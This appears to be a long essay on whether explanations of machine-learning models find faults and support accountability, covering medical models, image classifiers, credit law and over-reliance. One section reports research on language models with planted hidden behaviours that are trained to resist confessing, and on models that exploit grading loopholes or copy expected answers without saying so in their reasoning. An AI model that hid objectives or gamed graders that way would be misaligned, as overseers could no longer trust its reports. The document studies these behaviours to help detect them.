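The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without that care, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the treatment that had made them look safe.

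The project's test set could not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care, so rating them as low-risk made a model more accurate. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

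The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home as well. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive.

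By 2015 the choice between accuracy and readability was less stark. Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died, and fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which separate contributions add up. A graph can show each fⱼ, the contribution of one feature such as age, and a heat map can show each fᵢⱼ, the contribution of a pair of features. The model used 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 plots. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret.

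Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model as well. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. A doctor who agreed could delete those terms or redraw their graphs. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which revealed a different problem. The data held no readings in that range, apparently because the hospitals had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

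This is the best case for using explanations to find faults, partly because the graphs are the model, so there is no question of whether they represent it faithfully. Finding the fault still required a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would have gone unnoticed. The approach also needs a few dozen named features, which an X-ray classifier that works on pixels lacks.

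### Snow, message headers and a source tag

Developers rely on post-hoc explanations for models that nobody can interpret directly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested one such method, LIME, on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals on snow as wolves, whatever they looked like.

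The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, but the model had misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
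| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy because the fault was a visible patch and the two errors were already a clue to it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations.

LIME also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier trained on 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions, separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, a little better than guessing. The explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages; 99% of those were in the atheism group. When the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to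 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the original classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people recruited online, with no training in machine learning, to read explanations and mark words for deletion. Three rounds took under 11 minutes in total and improved the classifier's performance on the web pages, which these people had never seen. In an earlier study by other researchers, participants had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection, without explanations, and had not noticed the problem.

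Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output f(x) among the d pixels of the image, so that the shares add up:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

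A heat map of the shares indicates which parts of the image counted most. One older classifier was excellent at recognizing horses, but the hottest area on its maps was often the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small line of text there giving the source, which users of the benchmark had not noticed.

The researchers tested the idea by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse". Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from car to horse. A neural network adapted to the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its output.

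The network had a fault of its own, which the team missed when they checked its heat maps by eye for all 20 categories. They found it after software grouped the heat maps by similarity and showed an odd cluster among the aeroplanes. The network was partly relying on padding, the pixels that developers add around an image to make it square. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing how the images were padded strongly affected the network's outputs.

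### Planted faults

Successes like these do not show how many faults explanations miss. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and examined heat maps from various methods, including LIME.

| Planted fault | What the heat maps were like |
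|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| One training label in ten wrong | For a mislabelled image, nearly the same as from a model trained on the right label |
| Parameters accidentally reset to random values | With several methods, almost unchanged when the upper layers were reset |
| Images of a kind the model was not trained on | Often similar in appearance to those of a suitable model |

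The classifier relied heavily on the background. It could predict the labels "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy from pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals, and the heat maps made this reliance fairly clear.

Researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed identification software. The testers saw images, the model's answers and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated whether they would recommend the model from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 across the three methods. A model that relied on image backgrounds as a shortcut got 2, 2 and 3. Some testers still recommended it, although most said the heat maps had highlighted the wrong part of the image. Testers rejected a model with wrong labels more firmly, at 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that it was naming the wrong breeds.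 The explanations therefore added little when the answers were visibly wrong, and persuaded only some testers to reject the model when they were not. The researchers acknowledge that dogs are a familiar subject, and people judging unfamiliar images might rely more on the heat maps.

#### Suspected and unsuspected faults

A shortcut is easier to find for a tester who already suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished between testers who do and do not suspect one in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they used a model that estimates a child's bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or slightly blurred the background instead. They repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs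 of dogs.

To be certain that a model relied on the planted cue, they calculated a spurious score for the class j that the cue went with:

spurious score = P(output is j once the cue is added | output was not j before)

A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and cue.

Heat maps did reasonably well at confirming a suspicion that a model relied on the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for faulty bone-age models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. On images without a tag, the heat maps gave no usable sign of the fault. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look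 for it.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it was worse at detecting the blur. If the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty model looked like a normal one.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Only some of the 200 knew that a model might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives the median ratings.

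| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Explanations did raise some doubt among people who had not been warned. Those who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw none rated it 4. This doubt was not always specific to the faulty model, because people shown the ranking of training images rated every model 3, good or bad.

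*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues compared methods and reaches a more hopeful result. It finds that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people tend not to notice. The aeroplane padding example is consistent with this finding.

A tester who suspects that a model relies on a tag hardly needs an explanation. She can add the tag to some images, remove it from others and count how often the model's answer changes, which is how the spurious score works. Explanations would therefore be most useful for finding faults that nobody suspects, but in these experiments they were least effective at this. The horse tag shows that explanations can reveal such a fault under favourable conditions. The tag was in many of the images, well away from the horse, and someone examined the explanations. In hospital X-rays,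 the metal markers that helped a network tell hospitals apart resemble the planted tag, while a scanner's typical contrast is more like the blur.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

With general-purpose language models, researchers plant behaviours instead of image cues. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the quirks of the software that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders to list the features active inside the model, but searching the training data also helped a lot, and one model is not enough to determine which tool mattered.

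Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model to resist confessing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

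| Tools available to the investigator | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus putting the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three additions without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
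| Chat, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that used internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker of the two treatments against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, which are harder to audit in general. Even the best tool lost most of its advantage on conversation-trained models given the stronger treatment.

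Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the audit. The investigator sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a guess. People looking at heat maps had similar trouble. Stronger models or human experts might do better with the same tools, so the ranking may not hold for them. The behaviours are also artificial, and a fault that arises by accident in training may leave different traces.

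### Do sparse autoencoder features keep their meaning?

A feature is useful for finding faults only if its label holds on data other than the data that suggested it. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature, linked to a chat model declining harmful requests, that researchers had identified using a sparse autoencoder trained on chats. The feature failed to carry over when they gave the model ordinary web text. Features can also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If the features found change with the autoencoder, they may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model.

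Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features survive a change of wording. They took the 20 most active features for a sentence, paraphrased the sentence, and compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. For two lists of 20 with k features in common, this is

J = k / (40 − k)

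They did this for small open models from five families, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related kind of stand-in network. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the index at each model's worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, meaning roughly 9 to 16 of the 20 features remained. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or about 2 to 11 features. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features for disease, but a paraphrase with the same meaning activated features for workplace culture. A safety check that relied on the disease features would have blocked the original and let the paraphrase through.

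These figures come from a search for damaging paraphrases, so everyday rewording may do less harm. Some of the instability also comes from the models. In GPT-2, the oldest of them, replacing one word changed the predicted next word 21% of the time. A faithful explanation of an unstable model should change when the model does. Retraining the autoencoder brought it much closer to the model's real computation under such attacks, but the researchers could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

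Lee and colleagues mention successes with sparse autoencoders. The features of one trained on computer code helped a model with tasks that needed a particular kind of text pattern. Other autoencoders helped uncover mislabelled data that heat maps missed.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. The known problems they list for sparse autoencoders include features that never activate, duplicate features and features that differ between training runs. They also warn that a partial or wrong account of a model's internals can create false confidence. Standards of evidence are part of the difficulty. Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on mechanistic interpretability and found that none included a test that could have disproved its causal claim, though three included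 weaker checks. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is across the field.

### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

A language model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain, and it can reveal a fault outright, as when a coding agent writes that it will copy the expected answers into the program. Reasoning that mentions no fault is much weaker evidence that the model has none. In Young's tests with planted hints, even the most faithful model left the hint's influence out of its reasoning in about one case in ten.

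Earlier studies found similar results. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. Models began to favour A on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible reasons drawn from the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use it almost every time, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Companies have since replaced the models used in both studies, but Young's 2026 results show that the gap remained.

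Researchers found these omissions by changing a suspected cause, such as a hint they had written themselves, and checking whether the answer changed. They can't do this for a cause they don't suspect. A reader then has only the model's stated reasoning, and if it is fluent, nothing in it prompts them to look further.

### How far can the findings be trusted?

Lee and colleagues say an interpretation should meet three criteria before anyone uses it to judge a model. It should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on somewhat different data. It should also be predictive, so that people can use it to forecast how the model will behave on new inputs.

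The horse tag explanation does well on all three standards. If cutting out the tag had left the classifier's answer unchanged, the explanation would have been refuted. The cluster analysis found that the classifier relied on the tag across the set of horse pictures, in both upright and wide formats. The explanation also led to the strange prediction that the classifier would label a car as a horse if the tag was added to the picture, and it did. The heat map alone would have met none of the standards, since it only suggested the explanation and the edited pictures supplied the evidence for it.

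Anyone can check whether the model contains the asthma rule by reading the relevant term. The finding is also reproducible, since the rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 model all learned the rule. The important prediction is that asthma patients would die more often if the model's predictions were used to keep them out of hospital. Nobody has tested this, and nobody ethically could. Doctors accept it because of what they know about asthma.

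Sparse autoencoders have the most trouble with reproducibility, for the reasons above. Lee and colleagues rate them as failing that standard and as "maybe" on the other two, falsifiability and predictiveness. Attention maps, which show which earlier words a language model drew on, fail all three in their assessment. Concept bottleneck models must predict expert-chosen concepts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, before giving an answer. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves. These models are falsifiable but not predictive. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect information in a model's internal activity, is the only one of the four methods to pass on reproducibility. Written reasoning is not on their list. It is falsifiable when a researcher can alter the supposed cause, but it omits some causes most of the time, which makes it a poor guide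 to what a model will do next.

### Which methods find which faults?

| Fault | What has found it | What has missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading pattern in named features, such as asthma | An interpretable model read by someone who knows the subject | Accuracy on data from the same hospitals |
| A visible cue in one place, such as snow or a tag | Heat maps on images that contain the cue, then edited images to confirm it | Heat maps on images without the cue |
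| A cue that recurs across a large dataset, such as padding | Software that groups heat maps | People reading heat maps one at a time |
| A cue spread over the image, such as blur | Adding the cue and counting changed answers, once someone suspects it | Heat maps and TCAV |
| Wrong training labels | Visible mistakes in the model's answers, and sometimes sparse autoencoders | Heat maps |
| A hidden behaviour in a language model | Many varied prompts, and sometimes training data or internal activity | Asking the model directly |

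For the hospital's X-ray classifier, heat maps are worth using early, on images from every scanner and with software to sort them, because they may reveal that the classifier relies on a marker in the corner that nobody thought of. Heat maps that show nothing wrong do not rule out faults caused by contrast, blur or bad labels. Checking for those requires images from another hospital and a second reading of some of the diagnoses.

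## Do explanations make a model's decisions accountable?

An explanation can help a person challenge a decision if it describes what the model actually did and someone other than the model's owner can check it. It is less useful for showing who was at fault, and it does little to show that an organisation was right to use the model.

### Three purposes

When a lender's model refuses someone a loan, the applicant may want the decision changed, a court may want to know who is responsible for a mistake, and the lender may have to defend its use of the model. People call all three accountability, but each requires different information.

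| Purpose | Who needs the information | What it has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | The person it affects | The facts and factors that decided the case, in plain language, and any use of a feature that the law forbids |
| Assign responsibility | An auditor or court | The stored inputs, the version of the model, the threshold and what staff did |
| Justify the system | The organisation that uses it | Evidence about the whole model, such as its error rates by group and the reasons for predicting one thing and not another |

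*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that gives a person a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. It doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong or describe the model's internals. For example, just knowing that the model was very uncertain about a case might help an applicant.

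Contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse, which means trying to get a better decision next time. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change. If she contests the refusal instead, she suspects a mistake, and the lender may not want her to find it.

Assigning responsibility is harder because several organisations may each control part of a decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that each may not know how the rest of the system works. If a false record caused the refusal, the credit agency that supplied it may be at fault. If the lender used a model built for a different kind of customer, the lender is probably at fault. Experts can tell these cases apart by rerunning the decision and changing one thing at a time, but they need records that a short letter to the applicant will not contain.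 Górski also cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the results because "computer said so".

To justify a system, an organisation has to show that it works well enough and fairly enough for everybody it affects. Explaining one refusal does almost nothing to show this. The AI Act's duties on data, instructions and accuracy (Articles 10, 13 and 15) mostly serve this purpose.

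### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It also generally lets them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Lawyers argued for years over whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22.

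A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to court again, and the judges asked the EU court what the agency had to hand over.

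An expert in the Austrian case recommended giving CK the data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

The EU court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which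 is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. They mattered because the agency's account did not fit the refusal, and the court held that the agency must explain the difference. But CK could not easily check a new explanation herself. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

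This procedure also helps assign responsibility, since a judge can examine material that the applicant cannot. American courts took a different approach to COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. According to Górski, they accepted that its algorithm could stay secret because the decision had a separate rationale.

#### Credit and the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court interpreted this broadly enough to include a credit score if the lender relies heavily on it. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, automated processing only has to be "involved" in assessing the applicant. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Applicants can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision.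 But Górski finds the required content vague. An explanation of the "logic" could be anything from a note that the lender used AI to a full set of equations.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to obtain from the organisation that used a high-risk system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where no other EU law already grants it (European Commission, *Article 86*), so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. It may matter more in hiring, where a manager often makes the final choice and it is harder to meet the GDPR's condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing.

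It is also unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. That year's amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right may already be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

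### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give applicants they refuse "specific" principal reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, quotes the rule that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Like the EU court's "actually applied", this wording requires faithful explanations.

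The bureau issued two circulars about complex models. The 2022 circular, according to the law firm Venable (2023), advised that the duty applies even if a lender does not understand its own model well enough to comply. The 2023 circular concerned the bureau's sample form, which JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* describes as listing 23 common reasons and one open-ended one. Under that circular, lenders could not tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be too vague, and the lender would have to add details such as the type of shop or goods.

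In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons for this, saying that it wanted to reduce compliance costs and was cutting back its own enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that in the notice the bureau does not dispute the content of any of these documents.

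The duty to give reasons remains in force because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect that duty. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give applicants true and specific reasons, but it has less guidance on how to find them, and the bureau is less likely to check.

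Other regulators have not clearly filled the gap. In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that an AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they used AI, show a refused customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

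### One refused loan

An invented lender scores each applicant with the formula

S = 40 + 0.5I − D + 2Y − 6M

where I is yearly income and D is existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, Y is years in the current job and M is the number of recently missed payments. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns $60,000, owes $18,000, has been in her job for three years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 40 + 30 − 18 + 6 − 6 = 52, so the lender turns her down.

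#### The list of reasons

The lender must decide which factors were the principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one method, such as comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. With invented averages, these two comparisons might give the following results.

| Factor | Points below the average of all applicants | Points below the average of those who just passed |
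|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 1 |
| Income | 5 | 4 |
| Years in job | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it will name debt and income under one method but income and missed payments under the other, and both lists are accurate.

Such a list lets the applicant check the facts. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains, and can dispute any errors.

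Suppose the missed payment on her record belongs to somebody with a similar name. She would look for the error only if she received the list that mentions missed payments. Correcting the record would raise her score to 58, which is still too low. She couldn't learn this from the list, because it leaves out how much each factor counted and how close she was to approval.

#### The counterfactual

The lender could instead tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been $8,000 lower. That is better for recourse because it gives her a definite target, but it gives her no reason to check the missed payment. She might spend a year paying off $8,000 when correcting the record and paying off $2,000 would have been enough.

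The target may also be less reliable than it looks. The lender could equally have told her that she needed another $16,000 of income, worth eight points. If she changed jobs to earn it, she would lose the six points for her three years in the old job and score 54. Huang and Grote describe this as a general weakness of counterfactuals, which usually treat each feature as if it could change independently, when in real life one change often causes another. The lender might also have retrained the model or raised the threshold by the time she applies again.

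Neither explanation tells her why $1,000 of debt should take a point off her score, or whether 60 is a reasonable threshold. Górski considers this the main failing of technical explanations and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". In his view, the lender should give a justification that includes the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. He compares the lender to a judge who has heard an expert witness and cannot simply announce that the expert has decided.

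A justification like this would let the applicant challenge the reasons given, for example by replying that most of her debt is a student loan with low repayments. But staff could write a persuasive justification for a decision that the model made on other grounds, much as colleges have cited leadership to disguise discrimination in admissions. A justification therefore adds to a faithful account of the model's decision but cannot replace it.

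### When methods disagree

The lender's two lists differ even though anyone can read its formula, because each compares the applicant with a different group. With an opaque model, post-hoc methods also have to approximate what the model does, and they can approximate it differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six popular methods and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

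agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For the loan, with k = 2, the lists share only income, so the agreement is ½. The data scientists in the study often settled such disagreements with rules of thumb because they had no accepted way to decide which explanation was right.

This is a serious objection to using a post-hoc explanation as evidence in a dispute. If the applicant's and lender's experts use different methods, they may blame different factors, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them. An interpretable model, which Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, would settle what the model computed, but the loan example shows that people could still disagree about the main reason for a decision. A regulator could reduce that problem by specifying the comparison in advance, so that lenders do not choose it case by case.

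### Who picks the explanation?

When several explanations are true, a lender can choose the one that suits it. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. For example, if an applicant's debt and a missed payment both explain her rejection, the lender can cite the debt, which directs her attention to her own finances, instead of the missed payment, which might lead her to complain. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race, and an applicant who sees only the explanation cannot detect this.

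Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, including those the lender did not offer. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji but would have accepted him if he had had another year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but the effect of race is what gives him grounds for a complaint. They add that the counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision are mostly about things a person cannot change, so a single explanation will rarely serve both contestability and recourse.

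Checking every relevant counterfactual takes a lot of work. A model might reject a Black woman even if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n protected features, each with one alternative value, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations to test, or 31 for five features. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. This takes the choice away from the lender, although an applicant would still have to guess which ones to try. A regulator with access to the model could test all of them, and would also be better placed to notice if the lender had supplied a different model for the test.

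Counterfactuals of this kind miss some discrimination. The invented lender's formula does not include sex, so changing an applicant's sex would not change her score. But if women in the area more often return to work after a career break, they will get fewer points on average for years in the job, which will lower their average score. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in this way, according to PYMNTS. Finding this effect requires comparing results for men and women.

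### Is evidence of outcomes better?

Several writers on medical AI think that regulators should rely on evidence that a system works and stop asking for explanations. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares AI with drugs whose mechanisms were long unknown, such as aspirin. He adds that plausible theories have often led medicine to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. On his view, a good explanation of why something should work is weaker evidence than a trial showing that it does.

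*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) criticizes post-hoc explanations. Such explanations may not give the real reasons for a prediction, so they can give doctors a false sense of understanding, and their link to accountability is weak. The paper recommends that regulators focus on whether a system is safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly questions whether current methods can reliably explain individual decisions. It recommends thorough validation instead, but accepts that explanations can help developers examine a model as a whole.

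This argument is convincing when the aim is to justify a system. A hospital defending its use of an X-ray classifier should present miss rates for men and women at its own site, and heat maps for a few patients would add little. Outcome evidence is also the only way to detect how years in the job affects women's loan applications.

A trial of the model is less helpful to somebody who wants to contest a decision. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well across groups and still discriminate against an individual. Learning that the credit agency's scores were accurate on average would not have helped CK, who wanted to know why a score that looked very good had led to a refusal. A trial also cannot establish who was at fault when one decision goes wrong.

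Outcome evidence also needs a law that lets people use it to challenge decisions. Until July 2026, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules by using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A CFPB amendment then removed the test from the regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Many state laws still allow such claims, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Under the federal regulation, however, a refused applicant can still demand reasons but can no longer rely on the effects test to challenge a pattern of refusals.

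Outcomes are also hard to measure in lending. A hospital can learn that its classifier missed a case of pneumonia when the patient comes back ill or another doctor diagnoses it, but a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. If it refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, it cannot know how many of the 300 would have repaid, so it cannot calculate what share of creditworthy men and women it turned away. A proper trial would require it to lend to some of the applicants its model rejected.

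## Do explanations help people rely on a model only when it is right?

Explanations can help people reject a model's mistakes if they make those mistakes quick to spot. In several large experiments, explanations did not help people reject mistakes, and some explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a feeling, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate a model on a scale. Reliance is what people do with the model's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires recording people's decisions and comparing them with the correct answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort these decisions as follows:

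| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

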